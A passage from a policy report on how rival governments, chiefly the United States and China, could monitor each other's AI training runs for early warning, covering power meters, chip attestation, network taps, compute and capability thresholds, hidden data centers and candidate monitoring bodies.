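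Cooling data can help with both problems, because chips produce the same heat wherever their electricity comes from. A monitor can use the water's flow rate and temperature rise to calculate how much heat a water-cooled site removes. The example site's cooling system would need to move about three metric tons of water a second to carry away the 126 megawatts of heat from its computers with a temperature rise of 10°C. If the site removed much more heat than its metered electricity could produce, the monitor would have reason to look for another power source. But the water and pipes take time to warm and cool, so cooling data would not show the one-second rhythm of training.

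Analysts can photograph the cooling equipment from outside and estimate how much heat it could remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers turn such evidence into estimates of a site's power and computing capacity. For Colossus, estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with the published figure of 300. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to about 130,000 to 330,000 chips.

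The Federation of American Scientists notes that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction than for watching a finished site. In April 2025, for example, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations. A monitor could use such images to check when declared capacity is likely to become available, months before anyone can train a model on it.

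Infrared images record heat, so they can give some evidence that a finished site is operating. Wasil and colleagues consider them especially promising for finding concealed data centers. At a declared site with a good meter, they would add little beyond an independent check that the host could not easily prevent.

### What power data could add to a warning

In the earlier example, the monitor noticed that nearly all of a site's 50,000 chips had started working in step. A fast meter is probably the simplest instrument that could detect this. If it performed as well at a real site as in the simulation, the monitor would have a first indication within five minutes and stronger evidence within hours.

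From the meter, the monitor could put only a rough upper limit on the size of the job, and could not tell whether the chips were producing a powerful new AI system, a weather model or a long list of test results. The monitor also could not detect progress that came from better methods instead of more computing, such as the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues also give power monitoring a limited role in their draft treaty, as one of several ways to find AI chips.

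Power data would be most useful at a site whose owner says it only serves users, because a large training run there would stand out. At a site that trains one model after another, the meter would record the same pattern for each run, perhaps with a short pause in between, even if the newest run was the one the rival had most reason to fear.

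## What could the chips and the network report?

Power data can show that a site is training a model, but not which model or for what purpose. The chips and network cables inside the building handle the model itself, so a rival could learn more from records made there. A chip can send signed reports about itself, and a device on a network cable can record what passes through. The main obstacle is trust, because the host owns this equipment and might alter it, while the company that designed it may answer to the rival government.

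### How attestation works

Attestation lets a distant computer check what a chip is and which software controls it. It usually takes four steps.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the secret key can make one.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
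3. The distant computer sends a fresh random number. The chip adds its measurements and signs the whole message with its secret key.
4. The distant computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

If everything matches, a genuine chip was running approved firmware a moment ago. The random number rules out the reuse of an old report.

Passing the check doesn't show what a chip is computing, because the same firmware runs during training and inference. In the earlier example, the 50,000 chips that suddenly began working in step on a Monday could all have passed the check on both Sunday and Monday.

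### What chips can already report

Commercial chips can already report signed measurements. Nvidia offers a free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to owners of its data center chips. Software on the owner's servers collects the measurements from each chip and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with its reference values and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on request. The service attests only Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but a competing service from Intel also attests the older H100.

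Fleet Intelligence also sends telemetry in near real time, including each chip's power use, temperature and level of activity. Rahman and Tajdari used similar readings to tell training from other work, so a rival that received the telemetry often enough could try the same. But the signatures that Nvidia describes cover the integrity measurements, not the telemetry, which comes from software running on the owner's machines. A company looking for faulty chips has no reason to falsify the telemetry, but a government hiding a training run would have one.

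None of these reports gives the size of a training run or identifies the model. Chipmakers would need to write firmware that logs a chip's work to provide that information, and some older chips lack the security hardware to make such logs believable.

### Locating a chip by delay

A signed reply can also help to show where a chip is. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer sends a request and receives the chip's signed reply one millisecond later, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 100 kilometers away. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply this quickly, the chip isn't in China.

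The test gives only a maximum distance. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so a nearby chip may seem to be in another city. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

At a declared data center, the test could confirm that the listed chips were still in the area. If thousands of them stopped responding, or began responding from much farther away, the rival could ask about it the same day. But the test couldn't tell which of two neighboring buildings held a chip, or find unregistered chips.

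### The American push to track exported chips

Governments and companies are developing location checks to stop smuggling, not to warn of training runs. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for nine data centers the size of the example site.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. It gave no start date. Bloomberg described the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 chips,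 about twice as many as the example site has but a small share of the millions in use.

Congress may soon require the Commerce Department to make sure that advanced AI chips can be traced after export. Under the Chip Security Act, the department would do this either by checking where the chips are or by monitoring inventories. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3 to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which was the last approval needed to include it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

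The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March leaves the method open. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead of signal checks, and would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill doesn't require inspections to be random, which would give smugglers time to prepare.

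In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

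This system would be a poor basis for mutual warning because it would track American chips abroad and report to American officials. China would learn nothing from it about data centers in the United States. The United States might not learn much about Chinese data centers either, since another bill in the same package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese data centers would increasingly run on Chinese chips, which would need an attestation system that the United States would trust.

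### Why each side might distrust the chips

China has already objected to the idea of foreign chips that send information abroad. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*.

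Nvidia has since published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence software that runs on customers' servers, so a Chinese engineer can check what the software sends. Nvidia says the software can read data but not change settings. But the regulator had asked about the chip itself, which is much harder to check.

Beijing would have the opposite worry about a data center in Texas. Nvidia builds in the chips' keys, writes their firmware, sets the approved values and runs a checking service. If Washington secretly ordered the company to approve altered firmware, Beijing would still see the chips pass. Having Intel do the checking wouldn't help much, since Intel is also American and would still rely on the keys Nvidia put in the chips. A neutral body could hold the list of approved values, but it could not see inside the chips either.

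Specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, even if the manufacturer is honest. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore combines signed reports with physical inspections, arguing that most such tampering leaves damage an inspector could find.

### Saving snapshots of a model

Shavit's design would have AI chips save occasional evidence of the model they were training. At random moments, about once every ten days per chip in the worked examples, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and compute a hash of the copy. The chip would keep the hash where only the firmware could write, or send it to a server the monitor trusted.

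Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they found, the owner would have to produce a record of the training run that produced it, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the two sides would repeat selected stretches and check whether they got nearly the same weights. They would do this on a cluster of chips that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection, so that the inspectors never saw the data or the model.

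A rival could learn a lot this way, including the size of the training run, whether the data contained something worrying such as code for cyberattacks, and how the model scored on agreed tests. Power data can't supply most of this.

The design needs few inspections. Shavit calculated that inspectors would need to examine about 60 of an owner's 100,000 H100s a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

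Thirty days after the end of a run is too late for a warning, but Shavit notes that inspectors could act sooner by lowering the threshold and sampling continuously. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the 50,000-chip site would pass it in less than five days. A week later, about half its chips would have saved a snapshot from after that point, and inspecting four chips would give a 94 percent chance of finding at least one such snapshot. This would be about day 12 of a 46-day run. The inspectors would still have to check the owner's record to learn what they had found.

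Shavit presented the design as a list of technical problems to solve. The hardest was checking the training record, because researchers had already shown that owners could fool earlier methods of this kind. There was also no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until someone found one, the host would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the monitor could vouch only for the rest.

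The snapshots would also need new firmware, which chipmakers would have to write and enforce. Shavit points to a partial precedent in the firmware Nvidia used to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips. Nvidia mentions nothing like a snapshot in its description of Fleet Intelligence.

### Recording the network traffic

A newer design would record the data going in and out of the AI chips instead of relying on the chips to report on themselves. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes that the monitor put simple devices called taps on the network cables of a group of AI servers. Each tap would compute hashes of the passing data and send only the hashes out of the building. The host would keep the data, but if it later changed its records, they would no longer match the hashes.

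The monitor could then pick hashes at random and demand a check. The host would feed the matching data into a sealed environment inside its own data center, where at least three separate computer clusters would repeat the recorded work, including one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Nothing would leave the environment until the clusters' results agreed. If the chosen records passed, the monitor would learn only that they had passed.

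In this design, unlike Shavit's, no chip has to satisfy both governments. Cankaya thinks researchers should largely give up on building one that could. Cankaya writes that specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the newer design, the parts that both sides must be able to inspect do no computing. They include glass splitters that copy a light signal, one-way data links, and protective enclosures.

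As with sampling servers, 300 random checks would very probably expose a host that had falsified 1 percent of its records, whatever the size of the data center. A host that used only 1 percent of the example site for a secret run would need more than 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. So 300 checks would probably be enough to rule out a hidden run of worrying size, as long as the records represent roughly equal amounts of work and the taps capture all of it.

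The second condition is hard to meet for training. A chatbot's questions and answers pass through the cables at the edge of a group of servers, but most of the important traffic in training runs between the servers. The monitor would have to treat the whole training cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal connections, and engineers are still studying whether they can do that at a reasonable cost. Cankaya also proposes supporting measures, such as comparing a site's confirmed work with what its hardware could have done. Activity that never reached a tap would still show up as a gap between the two.

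Nobody has built the whole system. The hardware is meant to cost less than a tenth as much as the equipment it monitors and to take weeks or months to install, but neither has been demonstrated. Companies already sell network taps for other purposes, and one engineering firm is studying how to adapt them for AI. The host would have to accept guards, cameras or sensors at the site to protect the cables, so the design still requires physical access, which hosts may resist.

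Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, might eventually replace the sealed environment. They would let the host prove that a record was accurate without showing the underlying data to any device the monitor controls. Producing these proofs is still slow. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass by a model with 13 billion weights through 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words. Frontier models are far larger, though the monitor would need proofs for only a small sample of their work.

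### From later proof to live warning

Both designs come from work on compliance, and neither requires fast results. Cankaya regards late checking as an advantage, because the monitor can return to old records with better software and a cheat can't predict what that software will check for. But a government that wants early warning needs an answer while the run is still going.

The hashes would reach the monitor almost at once, but the monitor could not interpret them until someone checked the data behind them. If they stopped arriving, the monitor would notice immediately but would be as unsure of the cause as if a camera had gone dead. The network record would therefore be a worse first alarm than a good power meter, which the monitor can read without asking the host for anything.

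The delay in checking is partly a choice. Nothing in Cankaya's design prevents the monitor from demanding daily checks, and most of the process would be automatic. Early warning would also be an easier task than the one the design was made for. Knowing only how much of a site's computing goes to training could be enough for a first warning, though Cankaya argues that it is too little to enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on unapproved models.

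Checks could also make the host's own statements more useful. The design lets the host label its records, for example as answers to users or as a file transfer. If the host published these labels daily, its rival could read them immediately and test a few. If the company at the example site had labeled all its records as chatbot traffic when a tenth came from training, 29 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label.

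Chip and network records may be most useful after an alarm. If the power meter at the example site shows the chips working in step, the company might say it is running a long list of test questions through a finished model. That work can have the same rhythm as training, so more power data might not show which it was. The monitor could instead choose records from that afternoon and have the sealed clusters repeat the recorded work. If the results matched, Beijing could drop the question without seeing the model or the test. This check would also use different evidence from the alarm, so it would be less likely to repeat the same mistake.

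A failed check would be harder to interpret. Cankaya warns that a mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the monitor treated every fault as deliberate. The two governments would need to test the system together long enough to learn how often checks fail when the host is complying. They would also have to agree in advance on what the host must show after a failed check, since a dispute could easily last longer than the run that caused it.

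## Would a dangerous training run be noticed in time?

Meters, chip reports and network records could show a rival that a large training run is under way and roughly how big it is, but not how dangerous the resulting model will be. Early warning therefore depends on how well the size of a run predicts what the finished model can do, and on how much of the run is left when the warning comes.

### What makes a run dangerous

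*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) defines a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. This definition fits the MAIM argument well because it covers AI that automates AI research, the prospect behind much of the fear in MAIM. A rival government would probably also count any model that gave its owner a decisive military lead.

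Nobody can apply this definition to a run in progress because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it is trained. Lawmakers use the amount of training compute as a substitute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). California's and New York's frontier AI laws start at 10^26 FLOP.

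Proposals for international agreements differ much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four that would ban training above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 140-megawatt, 100,000-chip site in the earlier power example would reach the lowest limit in about seven hours and the highest in about 290 days.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter for picking out models that need closer evaluation. Monitors could use them the same way for early warning.

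### Why size predicts ability imperfectly

Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year as developers find more efficient methods. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year at the slow end of that range, or 1.7 × 10^24 at the fast end, which is well below the EU's threshold.

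Developers can also improve a model after the main run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is at most 10^24 FLOP, or about seven hours' work at the 100,000-chip site. A company can also use a large model to help train a smaller one, which may come close to the original's ability while staying under a threshold.

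A finished model can also perform better if it gets more computing power when people use it, for example to reason for longer or to try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* reports that none of the existing legal thresholds counts this computing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that the extra computing could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, though many of the techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of such computing need a large cluster, they may be possible only at sites that a monitor already watches.

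AI that does AI research can speed up all these improvements, as METR found at Anthropic.

### How much time a rival would have

The 100,000-chip site performs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so it would pass 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A one-gigawatt site with the same chips has about seven times the power and would cross the threshold in about four days. The largest site in the world is already about that size. The table compares these times with the delays of the main monitoring methods, assuming each works as its designers hope.

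| Source of the warning | Delay after the run starts | Time left before 10^26 FLOP at 140 megawatts | Time left at one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice from the host | None | 29 days or more | 4 days or more |
| Fast power meter, with a day of readings | 1 day | 28 days | 3 days |
| Network records, if checked daily | 1–2 days | 27–28 days | 2–3 days |
| Snapshots saved by chips, with a 10^25 FLOP trigger and a week's wait | 7–10 days | 19 days | None |
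| Monthly inspection | Up to a month | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Tests of the finished model | The whole run, plus a week or more | None | None |

Inspectors could get results from the snapshots sooner by examining more chips. Checks on deliveries, cameras and attestation can also produce results within a day, but they cover the hardware, not the training run.

If the two governments needed two weeks to ask about the run, get an answer and check it, they could finish about two weeks before the run passed the threshold at the smaller site. At the gigawatt site, the run would have passed the threshold about eleven days before they finished.

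This comparison overstates the problem at the gigawatt site, because a company with that much computing would have little reason to stop after four days. In three months the site could complete a run of about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Baker and colleagues describe frontier development as the work of thousands of chips over several months. If that remains true, a warning on the second day would still come before most of the run had taken place. However, the 10^26 FLOP threshold would be too low to distinguish an exceptional run from a routine one.

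The warning time may run out before the training run ends, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and a partly trained one may already be dangerous. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and that nobody has a way to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous copy has been saved, stopping the run would no longer remove the danger.

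### Notice from construction

Rivals get much longer notice of new capacity. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may help analysts estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold.

Agreed declarations would make this notice more useful, because companies' public announcements can be unreliable. The developer of the Ajman site first promised to finish within 15 months, by late 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase. A rival that relied on the first date would have expected the computing power about a year too soon.

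Construction reveals no more about intent than chip deliveries do, but it gives a rival more than a year to ask what a site is for and negotiate for a meter before anyone switches on the chips. The rival would have far less time to negotiate access after a run had begun.

### Arnold's objections, applied to agreed monitoring

In AI Frontiers, Arnold gave four reasons to doubt that rivals could observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Arnold wrote mainly about espionage, so these objections may be weaker or stronger when a state has agreed to be monitored.

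Arnold argues that computing, chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress, and that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it developed for much less than American companies spent on their best models. Senior American officials said it surprised them. DeepSeek had reported training the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active at a time. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that training would have taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

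Agreed monitoring could have detected DeepSeek's training run without giving any reason to worry about it. Spies might do better because they can look for the new algorithm itself, which a host would insist on excluding from any monitoring agreement. The objection therefore still holds unless the two sides also exchange information about what their models can do.

Progress may also come in sudden jumps, too fast for spies to report and officials to interpret. Agreed monitoring would partly solve this problem, because a power meter could raise an alarm on the first day of a run. But monitoring cannot help if the jump requires no large run. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) considers whether AI that improves AI could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing. Davidson took METR's findings at Anthropic as moderate evidence that it could, but still thinks a shortage of computing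 for experiments might slow it down. If progress can accelerate without more computing, a company's chips could keep drawing the same power while its research sped up.

Scattered development is a serious problem for spies, who would have to follow at least a dozen American developers, some with several sites. It matters much less if the owners declare their sites and the monitor installs the same instruments in each. The monitor could also add up activity across sites to look for a run split between them. Undeclared sites would still be hard to track.

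Agreed monitoring deals best with Arnold's last objection, that spying can itself cause escalation. Each side would know about and have consented to what the other was collecting, so a meter reading would not cause the kind of crisis that a captured agent might. Governments would probably still spy to check on undeclared sites and on the monitoring itself, but with better information from the meters, they might feel less need to take the biggest risks.

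### How fast an agreed trigger would age

Since size is such a rough guide, governments might prefer a trigger based on what models can do. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

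*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

Suppose the United States and China agreed today to notify each other of any model with a horizon of 100 hours. That is less than two doublings away, so public models would reach it in about seven months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. The IAEA's advisory group spent several years settling its numbers for nuclear material. If the AI talks took three years and the trend held, horizons would grow about a thousandfold before the talks ended, so the governments would have to agree on a schedule for revising the trigger instead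 of a fixed number.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the measured times humans take on the tasks could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date of a trigger by more than four months.

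Tenfold increases in AI time horizons also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A high score may also overstate what a model can do in a real laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful. But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A trigger based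 on checkable tasks might therefore go off too early, though models are improving at the work those tasks leave out.

Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one or two weeks per model, doesn't test every release and publishes horizons only for public models. Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Two governments could afford that, but they would have to repeat the work as models improved.

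Test results for current models could help a rival judge the next training run, even though the new model can't be tested until it exists. A large run is more worrying if the developer's last model could already do much of a researcher's job. Barnett recommends that the two countries share updates on their internal AI capabilities as well as the locations of major data centers. Judging a run this way assumes that ability grows in visible steps, and Barnett and Scher caution that it is unclear whether lesser abilities always appear before dangerous ones.

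### Sites that nobody declared

All the lead times above assume that the run takes place at a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing is the part of AI verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's database of large sites covers about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, though not always to a building. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too. That leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

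A million H100s in one place would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than any known site, so a hidden cluster that big is very unlikely. Smaller hidden sites are the realistic worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Running at the same speed as the chips at the example site, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over three months.

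Cooling equipment is the main feature that identifies large data centers in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and can fit into 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. A one-megawatt site has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-meter container.

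The classifier's record doesn't show how many ordinary buildings it would flag in a nationwide search. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without some idea of where they are. Satellites are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Satellites could give a government a list of places to ask about, but couldn't prove that the list was complete.

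A company can also avoid monitoring without hiding anything, by renting computing abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they used remotely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An arrangement that covered only sites in China and the United States would have missed those runs. To include them, companies would have to declare this rented computing, and the host countries would have to let the monitor in.

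Hidden capacity also weakens the reassurance from a quiet declared site. In another invented example, a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival will start a dangerous run this year, and the monitor would catch 95 percent of such runs at declared sites. A year without an alarm lowers that 5 percent to about 0.3 percent if there are no hidden sites, to 2.7 percent if the rival would be as likely to use a hidden site as a declared one, and only to 4.5 percent if the rival would choose a hidden site nine times in ten.

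The last case, a run at a hidden site, may be the most realistic if a large enough site exists, since a government planning a secret run would be unlikely to use a monitored one. Finding no warning signs at declared sites could reassure a rival only if it had other reasons to think that the hidden capacity was too small for the run it feared. Those reasons might come from chip sales records, satellites or spies.

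### When a warning would come in time

A dangerous training run is most likely to be noticed in time at a site whose owner says it serves customers. If a three-month run started there, a fast meter could detect it on the first day, leaving the two governments about 12 weeks to discuss it. Slower evidence, such as the chip snapshots, might also be enough. The odds are also fairly good when a host builds a much larger site than before, because the rival can ask about its purpose long before it opens.

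A company that trains one large model after another is harder to judge, because every run would trigger an alarm. Advance notices stating each run's planned size and the previous model's abilities could help, because a run ten times larger than the last would stand out. But much of that information would come from the host, and the monitor could check only part of it before the run ended.

Monitoring would probably not give warning in time if the dangerous step took only hours, as a small round of fine-tuning might, or happened at a hidden site. It would also fail if a company handed its research over to AI while its chips stayed as busy as before. People inside the company could notice that change, but METR needed eleven weeks to assess it at Anthropic. In that time a one-gigawatt site could complete 19 runs of 10^26 FLOP.

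## Who could be trusted to watch, and who would receive an alarm?

A meter that detects a training run on the first day is useful only if the rival believes the monitor who reads it. The monitor needs access to the building, enough expertise to understand the data, and independence from anyone who gains from the result. It must also pass on an alarm within hours and be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. No candidate meets all these conditions. The table gives a rough judgment of where each falls short.

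| Monitor | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rivals inspecting each other | As much as each allows the other | High | None, but each trusts its own staff | High | Possibly, on equal terms |
| A joint center | As much as each allows the other | High | Each side watches the other's staff | High | Possibly |
| A third state | If both invite it | High in only a few states | Doubtful for an ally of either | Moderate | Few candidates |
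| A new international agency | Set by treaty | Would have to be hired | Good, if its funding is secure | Years to create, then high | Unlikely under Trump |
| An existing UN body | None yet | Little in AI | Good, though both states have vetoes in the Security Council | Low | More to Beijing than to Washington |
| The China-backed AI organization | None yet | Unknown | Doubtful, with its seat in Shanghai | Unknown | Not to Washington |
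| Government AI institutes | Mainly to companies at home | High | Part of a government | High | Each trusts its own |
| Private evaluators | If the company invites them | High | Dependent on companies for access | Weeks for a full study | Doubtful in Beijing |

### What earlier treaties did

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined who carried out inspections under 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties, using an Uppsala University database covering 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the work in 95 percent of cases. International organizations supplied the inspectors in only 4.9 percent, compared with 47.4 percent in treaties with more members. The reasons are mostly practical. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections among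 many members are hard to coordinate. Other states also find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

Inspectors from organizations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the organization that watches for nuclear tests has a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities. Bilateral treaties relied more on satellites and other national technical means, and they contain all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with those means.

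This pattern is awkward for an AI deal between the United States and China. If they followed it, they would send their own inspectors. But early warning depends on instruments that run all the time, and those have mostly been used in deals monitored by agencies. The Sinai stations show that a deal between two states can include such instruments.

The percentages are weak evidence, though. With only 99 mechanisms in the database, 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones must be fewer than five cases. Several mechanisms may come from the same treaty, and the database leaves out agreements that governments failed to sign. It also records what negotiators chose, which may not have worked best. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside the question of whether Washington and Beijing would ever sign an AI treaty. They also warn that AI inspectors would have a harder job than chemical weapons inspectors,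 who look for a forbidden substance. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so someone has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

### The rivals themselves, or a joint center

If the two rivals inspected each other, each could rely on its own engineers rather than outsiders, and each would have to allow at home whatever inspections it demanded abroad. The United States did this for years with the Soviet Union and then Russia. China has less experience, but under a 1997 agreement it has let Russian and Central Asian officers inspect troops near their shared borders. However, a third country would have no reason to believe either side's inspectors, and hosts would suspect the inspectors of spying.

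A joint center would put both countries' staff in one organization. Brazil and Argentina have had one since 1991, after years of each running a secret nuclear program. Each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites, and all of them report to the same small agency in Rio de Janeiro. The IAEA checks the sites too. The jointly governed secretariat that Daley imagines for AI would look much like this. But Brazil and Argentina had largely stopped competing before they created the agency, while the United States and China are still rivals.

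A joint arrangement could also provide a site for sensitive checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions neutral data centers that the parties would build and guard together. Compute accounting and Shavit's snapshot design both need such a site. The brief was written by independent scientists and does not represent the UN's position.

### A third state

Britain is the most eager candidate. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement and has presented the country as an impartial mediator, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain also has unusual expertise in its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But Britain has exchanged intelligence with the United States since the Second World War, so Chinese officials could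 reasonably assume that anything a British inspector saw in China would reach Washington.

Singapore has better relations with both countries and, according to a headline in The Straits Times, has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. It would have to assemble most of the technical staff from scratch.

If no single country suits both sides, each could choose its own neutrals, but the monitors can then divide along the same lines as the rivals. Under the 1953 Korean War armistice, four countries checked whether either side was bringing in extra weapons. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and China and North Korea chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs soon disagreed over whether the teams could work freely in the North, and in 1956 the American-led command expelled the teams from the South.

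### A new agency, or one that already exists

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organization for a treaty with many members. Its first layer would be a global network that collects power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and telemetry that companies volunteer. The second layer would be on-site inspections, held after an anomaly, at a member's request, or routinely at the largest sites. The third layer would let certain computing anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation.

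The proposed agency would take its structure mainly from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors and long experience with private industry. It would take continuous monitoring from the network that detects nuclear tests. Much of the data in the first layer is too coarse for early warning, so the agency would still need fast meters inside the largest data centers.

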